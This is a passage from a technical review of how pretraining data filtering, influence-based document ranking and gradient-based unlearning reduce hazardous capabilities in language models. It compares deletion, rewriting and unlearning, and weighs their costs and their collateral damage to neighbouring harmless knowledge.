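When deleting the top-ranked documents doesn't change a model's behaviour, the ranking may have picked the wrong documents, or deletion may be too weak to show that they matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to separate these possibilities. They mainly studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence and took the 1,600 highest and 1,600 lowest. For each group, they retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters after deleting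 the examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions and replacing the answers.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight gave no reliable advantage over doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Deleting more examples did not consistently help. Replacing the answers with abstentions worked much better. The largest model originally abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions, which rose to 60% after rewriting the top-ranked examples and 63% after rewriting the bottom-ranked ones, but only to 50% after rewriting random ones. Changing the answers to the questions selected with EK-FAC evidently has an unusually large effect, even though deleting those examples did little.

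Luo and colleagues found the same pattern for safety refusal. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the unmodified model scored 0.841, where higher is safer. Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it more, to 0.806. Rosser and Lee had more success with refusal, but they deleted a larger share of the data, and their best rankings came from the probe and the judge.

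Rewriting teaches the model something new instead of withholding something, so it is not a way to build a forget set. Pretraining documents also have no separate answer to replace. The closest equivalent is IF-Guide, which trains the model against toxic tokens and likewise worked far better than deleting the top-ranked documents.

In the refusal experiment, the edits changed whether the model refused harmful requests but had little effect on what it knew about hazardous subjects. Across all the retrained models, HarmBench scores ranged from 0.416 to 0.863, while WMDP scores stayed between 0.600 and 0.639.

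### Unlearning documents within one topic

Matlin and colleagues used the stricter control, with unlearning in place of retraining. For each of 24 topics, they made OLMo 3 unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on a benchmark, and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. Each update combined the gradients of the retain and forget losses, scaled to the same length:

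g = g_retain/‖g_retain‖ − g_forget/‖g_forget‖

Moving the weights against g lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. Training stopped once the model predicted the forget set as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of the same documents. Three random seeds for each topic gave 72 comparisons per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Median extra damage from top-ranked documents, in points | 95% interval |
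|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The ranking clearly picked out the documents that mattered within a topic only for social reasoning. Unlearning the top-ranked documents hurt performance on ARC-Challenge slightly less than unlearning random ones. Unlearning also does some damage whatever the documents are. Matlin and colleagues found that unlearning random documents from the whole corpus hurt ARC-Challenge performance more than unlearning most single topics did.

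The size of the control is uncertain. The paper describes equal forget sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 top-ranked ones. If the data page is right, the social-reasoning result is more impressive, because removing the 200 top-ranked documents did more damage than removing 1,000 random ones. But the results for the other benchmarks would be harder to interpret, since the larger control might have hidden a small advantage for the ranking.

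Matlin and colleagues also checked whether unlearning mainly damaged the intended benchmark. For each target benchmark, they used the topic with the highest influence on it and divided the damage to the target by the average damage to the other three benchmarks. For SocialIQA, the ratio was 8.6 for top-ranked documents and 11.6 for random documents on the same topic. For MMLU STEM, the ratios were 0.04 and 0.10, so the other benchmarks were damaged far more, on average, than the target. In both cases, unlearning was less selective with documents ranked by influence than with random ones.

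Earlier work gives some reason to accept unlearning as a substitute for retraining. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, proposed UnTrac, which makes a model unlearn one training dataset at a time and measures how much the model's loss on a test set rises. They compared the results with those of retraining without each dataset, keeping the number of training steps fixed so that leaving out a large dataset didn't also shorten training.

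One experiment with UnTrac used four small synthetic datasets that shared the test's task, its answer format, both or neither. Retraining showed that the task mattered more than the format. UnTrac reproduced this, while the other methods tended to overrate data that shared only the format or underrate data on the right task. UnTrac was also more accurate than those methods at estimating how eight pretraining datasets contributed to toxic, biased and false output from a model with 125 million parameters.

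Using unlearning to check a gradient-based ranking is still partly circular. One step of plain unlearning on document z moves the parameters by η∇L(z), where η is the step size. This changes the loss on a query q by about

η ∇L(z)ᵀ ∇L(q)

which, apart from the step size, is the influence formula without the curvature matrix. A document can therefore pass the test because its gradient points the right way in the finished model, even if the model learned the capability from other documents. Taking many steps makes the two calculations less alike, but both still start from the same gradients. Isonuma and Titov validated UnTrac on whole datasets, which is much easier than validating a choice of 200 documents within a topic. Matlin and colleagues accept that their test supports the map of corpus regions without identifying individual documents as causes.

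### What carries over to hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and part of it consists of specific facts. A model retrained from scratch has no earlier training stage in which it could have learned a deleted fact, so the explanation that the behaviour was already present doesn't apply. That explanation applies when a developer filters only the mid-training or fine-tuning data, because the model would still have its knowledge from pretraining.

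Quirke and colleagues' biosecurity experiment fits this reasoning, because their model was pretrained on filtered data and still had much of the knowledge to learn. Their random deletion removed mostly specialist text, so it was close to a same-topic control, and deleting the top-ranked tokens still did far more damage. This is the most encouraging result for hazardous knowledge. However, the experiment used MAGIC, which does not scale to a pretraining corpus, and it measured loss, not the ability to carry out a task.

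The general part of the capability is still hard to remove because thousands of documents explain basic laboratory science, much as every part of OLMo-3's fine-tuning data encourages assistant habits. Knowledge of a rare fact about a pathogen is more like refusal, which depended on identifiable examples. Retraining without the specialist papers, the test proposed earlier for the contrastive score, would also show which questions depend on those papers and which on general documents. The model would still answer the second group correctly, just as assistant habits returned after training on code.

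The existing deletion tests on pretraining data concern toxicity and induction heads, and the effects were mostly small or temporary. No published study appears to have deleted the pretraining documents ranked highest for a hazardous capability and compared the result with deleting random documents on the same topic.

The LLM judge would probably also work on specialist hazardous papers, which a capable reader can recognise. Its success is little evidence about textbooks, because a judge that looks for dangerous content would leave them in the data whether or not the capability depends on them. For textbooks, a developer would need to compare deleting the top-ranked ones with deleting random ones on the same subject. If the hazardous capability falls equally in both cases, the ranking gives no reason to delete one textbook rather than another.

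## Hazard reduction and lost capability across cutoffs

To choose a cutoff, a developer needs to compare the results of several. The developer keeps the ranking fixed, picks a series of cutoffs, trains a model from scratch on the documents that each cutoff leaves, and tests every model on hazardous and harmless tasks. The developer then plots each model as a point on a graph, with the reduction in hazardous capability on one axis and the retained harmless capability on the other.

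One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The trade-off frontier is the curve through the points that no other point dominates. In the invented corpus, deleting the top 15 documents by hazard influence removes 35% of the hazard influence and 20% of the control influence. Deleting the 50 documents with positive contrastive scores removes 40% and 16%, so the second deletion dominates the first. These percentages come from sums of influence scores, and a developer would have to retrain the model to measure the actual hazard reduction and lost capability.

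All the models should train on the same amount of text, so that a large deletion doesn't also shorten training. The developer can do this by starting with a larger pool and applying the same cutoff to all of it. If training needs N documents and the cutoff deletes a share p, the pool must contain N/(1 − p) documents. That is about 11% more than N for a 10% deletion and twice N for a 50% deletion.

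### The nearest harmless field

An average over many subjects can hide serious damage to one of them. If a benchmark weights 20 subjects equally and a filter lowers accuracy in biology by 10 points without affecting the rest, the average falls by only 0.5 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

As the cutoff moves down, a biosecurity filter removes ordinary biology before other harmless subjects. A classifier scores a virology paper as more likely to be hazardous than a poem, and an influence ranking places biology textbooks high. A developer therefore needs a separate test of the model's ability in the harmless field closest to the hazard.

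In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to keep it from learning biology. Their weak filter deleted only the articles classified as biology, and their strict filter also deleted those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They plotted the loss on biology against the loss on general topics and, separately, against the loss on subjects closely related to biology, where a strict filter does most of its damage.

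A method that deletes no documents did better than both filters. It confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. At any given loss on harmless topics, it gave a higher loss on biology than either filter, though it slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. Even the best cutoff for deletion may therefore do worse than other methods.

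### Anthropic's sweep over harmfulness scores

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested a range of cutoffs at Anthropic for filtering out knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining corpus for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP, and harmless capabilities with chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, MMLU as a whole, mathematics, code and prose.

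For multiple-choice tests, they calculated how much of its margin over guessing a model kept:

score = (accuracy with filtering − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy without filtering − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that filtering left accuracy unchanged, and 0 means that the model can only guess. At a threshold of 0.939, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The model kept 5.8 of its 8.7 percentage points above guessing, a score of 0.67. No harmless test showed a significant drop.

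The 33% sounds large because the unfiltered model scored only a little above chance. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, filtering lowered k from about 12% to about 8%. Chen and colleagues give both accuracies to within 0.4 points, so the drop is probably real, but it is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that can answer most of the questions.

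For prose and code, they used perplexity:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

Again, 1 means no change, but here 0 means that perplexity has doubled, which is far from a complete loss of knowledge. A fall of 0.05 in the code score therefore does not represent the same loss as the same fall in the chemistry and biology score.

Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, so they compared filters by plotting WMDP scores against scores in these two subjects. With the filter they chose, four of the five tests of harmless capabilities showed no apparent damage at any threshold, and the mathematics results were noisy. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that filtering preserved general knowledge while lowering performance on proxy questions about biological threats.

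One of Anthropic's filters failed even though its components had done well on labelled examples. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents flagged. A prompted large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 and a small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used it as a second step after the small classifier. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered performance on WMDP, but filtering with both steps slightly raised it. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which were a language model's answers to test questions.

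They name influence functions as future work, as a way to find the pretraining examples that contribute most to harmful capabilities.

### Deleting documents or deleting tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a wide range of cutoffs. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a safer proxy target and biology as the neighbouring field. They trained 521-million-parameter models on educational web text after filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens, and measured the loss on medical papers and biology preprints. They compared filtering with a classifier that classified whole documents to filtering with one that classified single tokens. For the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology.

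The make-up of the corpus helps explain this. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical, so document filtering discarded about one harmless token for every medical one. It also missed medical passages in other documents. About 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens, so at least 59% contained some and still passed the filter.

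The difference grew with model size. When Rathi and Radford replaced medical tokens with a placeholder at 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the resulting model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching a model trained after document filtering took about 1/30. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the field nearest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

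A developer can also apply the cutoff to individual tokens, as IF-Guide does, but a very high score on a single token may be an error.

### Noisy labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling errors matter, by flipping some of their best token classifier's labels at random. That classifier had an accuracy a of 0.89 against their reference labels. After flipping a share r of its labels, the error rate is

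1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

because a label is right if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and flipped. Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. At low error rates, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, while at high error rates further errors mattered less. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar early drop when they tried to filter Spanish out of a bilingual corpus: missing even a few of the Spanish texts quickly made the filter less effective.

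A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier if the model is large enough. It removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filtering brought the larger models closer to the frontier but also raised the loss on harmless text. The models did not learn from the filtered tokens, so part of that rise may be due to having less text to learn from.

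The same argument could justify a low influence cutoff, but only for harmless knowledge that many documents repeat. The model could lose all knowledge of a harmless research topic that only five papers cover.

When Rathi and Radford set each of their classifiers to flag 20% of the tokens, the more accurate classifiers made better filters. This seems to conflict with the failure of Anthropic's two-step filter. The results probably differ because Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on the kind of web text they later filtered. Similarly, an influence method that accurately predicts the effects of deleting fine-tuning data may still rank a pretraining corpus badly.

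### Diminishing returns in protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) compares four nested data filters for models that learn from protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans. The next removed those from viruses that infect any eukaryote (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and the third removed all viral proteins. The broadest also removed other organisms' proteins that are closely related to viral ones. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all for the same number of steps.

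For the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the entries and raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The broadest removed 4.8% and raised it by 0.161. Per entry, removing the first 0.11% raised the loss roughly 70 times as much as removing the rest. Even the broadest filter barely affected the study's main measure of harmless capability, the loss on non-viral proteins, which stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's.

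That result is an average over a sample of 3,000 non-viral proteins of all kinds, so it could hide damage to the nearest field, which here would be the non-viral relatives of viral proteins. The broadest filter deletes those relatives.

A developer who averaged over all viruses could also report a large reduction in hazard when the model's knowledge of the most dangerous ones had changed much less. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total damage among the virus families with enough test sequences to compare. Most of the effect was on human-infecting viruses that the study does not class as pathogens of concern. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between filters may be due to chance.

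### Sweeps over an influence ranking

None of these sweeps used influence scores. Anthropic's researchers ranked text with classifiers that score its content, as did Rathi and Radford. Maiwald and colleagues sorted proteins by the organism they came from. Rathi and Radford describe their classifier as a proxy for influence, note that some text improves a capability without containing the relevant knowledge, and suggest filtering by attribution in future work.

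The trade-off between hazard reduction and lost capability probably depends on how the documents are ranked. A classifier trained to separate hazardous science from ordinary science is meant to give textbooks low scores, so the model should stay good at ordinary science until the threshold is very low. An influence ranking would remove some textbooks early, so the model would probably get worse at ordinary science sooner, but its hazardous capability might also fall further. It is unclear which ranking would give the better trade-off.

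Coalson and colleagues have come closest to finding out, using toxicity as the proxy. As described earlier, they deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of documents, and no cutoff reduced toxicity much without damaging fluency. They don't describe replacing the deleted text, so part of the damage at 50% may come from training on half as much.

They also varied the share of tokens that IF-Guide penalises, this time in a 410-million-parameter model.

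| Share of tokens penalised | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Perplexity | Word-prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 20.8 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 0.32 | 20.8 | 49% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 21.9 | 46% |
| 2.5% | 0.11 | 26.3 | 44% |

The first 0.5% of tokens gave more than half of the total reduction in toxicity, with no measurable loss of capability. Going from 2% to 2.5% lowered toxicity by only 0.03 and raised perplexity by 4.4.

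Retraining without a forget set would delete these tokens instead of penalising them. Coalson and colleagues tested something very close to this by setting the penalty to zero, so that the model learned nothing from the selected 2% of tokens. Toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.30, and perplexity stayed at 20.8. Replacing the documents flagged by a toxicity classifier lowered toxicity only to 0.36. So influence scores can produce a better forget set than a content classifier, at least for toxicity. However, the influence scores selected tokens while the classifier selected whole documents, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this difference alone could favour the influence scores.

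Quirke and colleagues tested one cutoff for hazardous knowledge and reported no measure of harmless capability. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee plotted how one chat behaviour changed as they removed more examples, but they ranked the examples with an LLM judge rather than by influence, and random deletion worked just as well. No published study appears to have tested a range of cutoffs on an influence ranking for a hazardous capability.

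### What a full sweep would need and cost

The ranking should come from a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, noisy outliers should be removed from the ranking, and the questions used for scoring should differ from those used for testing. Because influence can be concentrated in a few documents, the cutoffs should be closer together near the top, for example at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the documents. At each cutoff, the developer would compare deleting the most influential documents with deleting random documents from the whole corpus and random documents on the same subject. The developer would test each model on the hazardous capability, the nearest harmless field and some more distant fields.

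The unfiltered model also has to perform well enough for a loss to show. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give any signal on multiple-choice medical exams. With 1,200 questions and an accuracy of about one third, each model's score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so a test of that length could easily miss a drop as small as Anthropic's 2.9 points. The log-probability of the right answer is usually a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

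Five cutoffs, three kinds of deletion and three random seeds make 45 training runs, and three runs without deletion bring the total to 48. The table gives rough costs for two sizes of model, using the common rule that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The price and speed come from Maiwald and colleagues, who assume $4 an hour for an H100 processor working at 34% of its peak speed. The scoring times come from Coalson and colleagues. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 H100-hours with a one-billion-parameter model, or about 58 after a 2.5-fold speed-up, and 7.5 hours with a 160-million-parameter model.

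| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 100 H100-hours | 17,000 H100-hours |
| All 48 runs | 4,800 H100-hours | 830,000 H100-hours |
| Scoring with a model of the same size | 1,200 H100-hours | 200,000 H100-hours |
| Scoring with a 160-million-parameter model | 150 H100-hours | 3,750 H100-hours |
| Total cost, scoring with a model of the same size | about $24,000 | about $4 million |

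An academic group might afford the smaller sweep, but its models would probably know too little about hazardous subjects. At the larger size, retraining costs about four times as much as scoring, so better attribution software would reduce the total only modestly. Dropping the same-subject control or using one seed would save more but make the result harder to interpret. Coalson and colleagues consider even scoring too expensive for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters trained on trillions of tokens.

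### Where cheaper versions could mislead

If a developer runs the sweep on small models to choose a cutoff for a large one, a broad forget set could look less useful than it would be on the large model. Filtering had more effect on larger models in both Rathi and Radford's and Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, and in the protein models the extra benefit of the broader filters also grew with size. If a small model also produced the ranking, word matching could put the wrong documents at the top.

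Filtering only the later part of training would save compute too, since all the models could share an early stage. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. A developer who tested cutoffs this way might wrongly conclude that none of them work.

Keyword search could replace the influence scores. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to test questions lowered accuracy on those questions, and the drop was larger when the documents were chosen by BM25, a keyword search method, than by an embedding-based retriever. But keyword search would seldom select a general textbook, so ordinary science capability would appear unharmed at every cutoff.

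Influence scores that take little compute can make hazardous and ordinary biology look inseparable when they aren't. Suppose a developer uses TrackStar, which predicted the effects of retraining poorly in Quirke and colleagues' test, and finds that both capabilities decline together at every cutoff. The two may depend on the same documents, in which case no forget set could separate them. Or the ranking may be so noisy that it selects biology documents almost at random. Comparing the ranking with random deletion of biology documents wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because random deletion would give the same curve in either case. Instead, the developer could add a few thousand documents about an invented hazardous topic to the corpus before training and check whether the ranking finds them. If it does, and deleting them removes the invented knowledge without hurting ordinary biology,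 a noisy ranking becomes a less likely explanation for the joint decline.

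## Harmless documents in gradient-based unlearning

Unlearning a harmless textbook can do more damage than deleting it and retraining, so a cutoff that works for deletion may include too many documents for gradient-based unlearning.

### Forget loss and retain loss

Most unlearning methods minimise forget loss + α × retain loss, the sum introduced at the start. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises as the model gets worse or changes on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

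*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. Its forget loss is the log-probability of the forget set's text, so minimising the loss makes that text less likely. The loss has no lower limit, so training can continue until it ruins the model.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It compares the probability p that the model gives a text with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write its forget loss in a form that simplifies to

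(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a constant. Differentiating with respect to log p gives the strength of the push relative to gradient ascent:

2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it drops to about 0.02 once the text has become 100 times less likely.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, changes activations instead of probabilities. If M(x) stands for the activations on a forget text x at a chosen layer, RMU minimises

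‖M(x) − cu‖²

where u is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and old activations on the retain set. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, show that the average forget loss splits into two parts, the distance of the mean activation from the target and the spread of the activations around their mean. Minimising both moves the whole forget set to a single point. If a textbook page and a hazardous protocol both end up there, the later layers can no longer tell them apart.

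### Why unlearning a textbook does more damage than deleting it

Let g_f be the average gradient of the loss on the forget set, g_r the gradient of the loss on the retain set, and η the step size. The estimate used earlier for unlearning a single document also applies here: an ascent step on the forget set changes the retain loss by about

η g_f · g_r

If the dot product is positive, making the model worse on the forget set also makes it worse on the retain set.

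For comparison, the influence formula predicts that deleting one document z out of N, and then retraining, changes the retain loss by

(1/N) g_rᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An influence score includes the inverse curvature matrix H⁻¹, which reduces the weight of common knowledge. If hundreds of chapters explain the same chemical reaction, the loss curves steeply in the directions that encode it, and H⁻¹ shrinks that part of the gradient. This reflects the small effect of removing one chapter when the model can still learn the reaction from the others. An ascent step doesn't include H⁻¹, so common knowledge counts in full. In the two-parameter model from the first section, the steep direction supplied 1% of the influence score but would supply half of an ascent step.

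The harm from deletion is also limited, because the model ends up no worse than one that never saw the textbook. Gradient ascent can go past that point and teach the model that the textbook's statements are unlikely.

The average gradient of a mixed forget set is the weighted average of the gradients of its parts, so its dot product with g_r is a weighted average too. Suppose the dot product is 0.1 for hazardous documents and 0.8 for harmless ones. A clean forget set then has a dot product of 0.1, and one that is half harmless has

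0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45

With a step size of 0.01, each step raises the retain loss by 0.001 for the clean set and 0.0045 for the mixed one. The mixed set probably also needs more steps. If the gradient on the hazardous test questions has a dot product of 1.0 with the hazardous documents and 0.4 with the harmless ones, a step on the mixed set raises the hazardous loss 70% as much as a step on the clean set. To match the forgetting from one clean step, the mixed set would then raise the retain loss by 0.0045/0.7 ≈ 0.0064, more than six times as much as the clean set.

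In the invented corpus, a contrastive score with a weight of 1 selected 10 specialist papers and 40 textbooks, which seemed a reasonable set to delete. With the same dot products, that set would score 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66 as an unlearning target, because four-fifths of its documents are harmless textbooks.

The retain loss can offset some of this. Adding it changes the step to η(g_f − αg_r), and the retain loss changes by about

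η(g_f · g_r − α‖g_r‖²)

If g_r has length 1, keeping the retain loss steady requires an α of 0.1 for the clean set and 0.45 for the half-harmless set. A larger α also slows forgetting wherever hazardous and retained knowledge overlap, and it protects only the subjects that the retain set covers.

All of this describes a single small step, and the evidence is mixed on whether the dot product predicts the damage from a full unlearning run. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) made a model unlearn facts on various topics and measured the drop in accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The drop had no correlation (−0.02) with the similarity between the topic's gradient and MMLU's. MMLU may be too broad to show damage to neighbouring knowledge, but the result is a reason not to forecast the damage from dot products alone.

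### A random 5% of the forget set can be enough

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many hazardous documents unlearning needs. They applied the unlearning methods RMU and NPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, using either the full WMDP forget set or a random sample of it. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 64.7% of the biosecurity questions, 44.5% of the cybersecurity questions and 58.5% of MMLU.

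| Method and subject | WMDP accuracy, full set | WMDP accuracy, random 5% | MMLU accuracy, full set | MMLU accuracy, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 30.5% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| NPO, biosecurity | 25.9% | 27.5% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 26.4% | 26.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 31.8% | 32.8% | 56.8% | 57.2% |

The random 5% worked about as well as the full set. Pal and colleagues found the same pattern on MUSE, a benchmark for making models forget the Harry Potter books and a collection of news articles. Choosing the sample by gradient size, by activations, or by how well the model had memorised each text rarely did better than choosing it at random.

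The small samples need more passes. RMU normally goes through the WMDP forget set once, while a 1% sample took more than 70 passes to reach a similar result. Seventy passes through 1% of the documents is 70% of one full pass, so the model processes roughly as much text either way, but from far fewer different documents.

Pal and colleagues attribute much of the effect to keywords. They had another language model pick out the words in each sample most relevant to biosecurity, then made the target model unlearn only those words, without the surrounding sentences. This produced most of the drop in WMDP accuracy. They suspect that the effect depends on the documents in these benchmarks being closely related, and would shrink if the documents were independent.

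Wang and colleagues found a similar tolerance within documents. The result hardly changed when they masked up to about 30% of the tokens in the WMDP forget texts, or when they had a language model rewrite the texts.

Fine-tuning may undo unlearning more easily when the forget set is small. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned NPO models on harmless data, such as school mathematics problems, some of those unlearned on small samples recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than those unlearned on the full set. The model unlearned on 5% of the biosecurity texts did resist adversarial prompts at least as well as the one unlearned on all of them, answering 48.7% of questions correctly after the attack, compared with 52.3%.

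If unlearning can work as well with 5% of the hazardous documents as with all of them, leaving some out does little harm, while including harmless ones could do a lot if the dot products are reasonably accurate. That would favour a short forget set from the very top of a cleaned ranking. But this argument combines a benchmark result with a first-order approximation, and both need testing.

### Facts left out of the forget set

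Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested incomplete and over-broad forget sets in one experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on facts about invented authors and chose 20 of them as targets. The model learned ten facts about each target, but the forget set contained only five of these. A second version added five facts about each target that the model had never seen. Kim and colleagues then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent without a retain loss and measured the probability of the right answers.

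| | Learned facts in the forget set | Learned facts left out | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Forget set of learned facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Never-seen facts added | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Unlearning with the first forget set lowered the probability of the omitted facts barely more than that of facts about authors unrelated to the request. The drop came from the model getting worse in general, not from forgetting that spread from one fact about an author to another.

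This conflicts with the idea that unlearning tolerates an incomplete forget set. The conflict most likely arises because an author's birthplace is unrelated to the titles of her books, whereas papers on one branch of virology share vocabulary, methods and background. The effects of RMU may also spread further than those of gradient ascent because RMU disrupts the activations of any text that resembles the forget set.

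Patil and colleagues saw forgetting spread within a topic. They left 10% of the facts on each topic out of the forget set, and after gradient ascent the model could reproduce almost none of those either. Its score for matching the reference answers on the omitted facts fell from 1.00 to 0.05. However, its score on related facts that it was supposed to keep also fell, from 0.82 to 0.19. Much of the seemingly helpful spread may therefore be indiscriminate damage that also reaches the omitted facts.

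A short forget set is probably enough to suppress a hazardous subject as a whole, especially when the test is multiple-choice. It is much less likely to remove a rare fact that appears only in the omitted documents, so developers should check such facts individually.

### Harmless or useless documents in the forget set

In the last row of Kim and colleagues' results, adding facts the model had never seen barely increased the intended forgetting, but it cut the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. The damage looks smaller when measured by the overlap between the model's generated answers and the correct ones, which fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

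Kim and colleagues also compared three automatically built forget sets for the same kind of data. Facts from outside the model's training data made up 91%, 68% and 54% of the sets. Gradient ascent raised the retain loss, which had a baseline of 0.45, by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. The cosine between the gradient on the outside facts and the gradient on the retain set fell in the same order, from 0.84 to 0.46 to 0.28. Here the gradients did predict which forget sets would raise the retain loss most, though there were only three sets to compare.

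The model has usually learned a textbook well, unlike a never-seen fact. As the low-loss penalty implies, text that the model predicts confidently has a small gradient, so gradient ascent on a textbook may do little damage at first. This protection lessens as the text becomes less likely and its gradient grows. RMU offers no such protection because it moves activations regardless of the model's confidence. A garbled page with a huge gradient, which can rank high by mistake, is more like Kim and colleagues' contaminant than a textbook is. Removing noisy outliers is therefore even more important before unlearning than before deletion.

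Work on worst-case forget sets comes closer to the case of the textbook, although it concerns images. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for the training examples whose influence is hardest to erase. They alternated between unlearning a candidate set and changing the set to include examples that the unlearned model still got right. This search tends to find typical examples, which the rest of the data makes redundant.

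When Fan and colleagues removed a worst-case 10% of a set of small photographs and retrained, the classifier still got every deleted image right, and its accuracy on new images was 94.7%. Deleting redundant examples had cost nothing and erased nothing. Then they tried nine approximate unlearning methods. Two of them, which shift the boundaries between classes to misclassify the forget set, did far worse on worst-case sets than on random ones:

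| Method | Test accuracy, random forget set | Test accuracy, worst-case forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Boundary expanding | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| Boundary shrinking | 87.5% | 72.1% |
| Random labelling | 93.7% | 93.8% |

So unlearning a forget set can be very harmful even when deleting it does no harm. This depends on the method, though. Random labelling also trains the classifier to give wrong answers on the forget set, but it did no such damage.

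### Pruning the forget set

Patil and colleagues try to limit collateral damage by removing unusual items from the forget set before unlearning. Across topics, they found that the model kept less of its general ability when the forget set's activations were more spread out (a correlation of −0.71). Their method, UPCORE, finds outliers with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and isolates unusual items after only a few splits.

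The main experiments in UPCORE pruned 10% of the facts on each topic and made an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn the rest. Gradient ascent lowered a combined measure of retained ability from 0.433 to 0.182 with the full forget set, to 0.211 with random pruning and to 0.350 with UPCORE's pruning. The model scored below 0.02 on the forget set in all three cases. In tests that pruned up to 50%, most of the improvement in the trade-off between forgetting and retained ability came from the first 10%.

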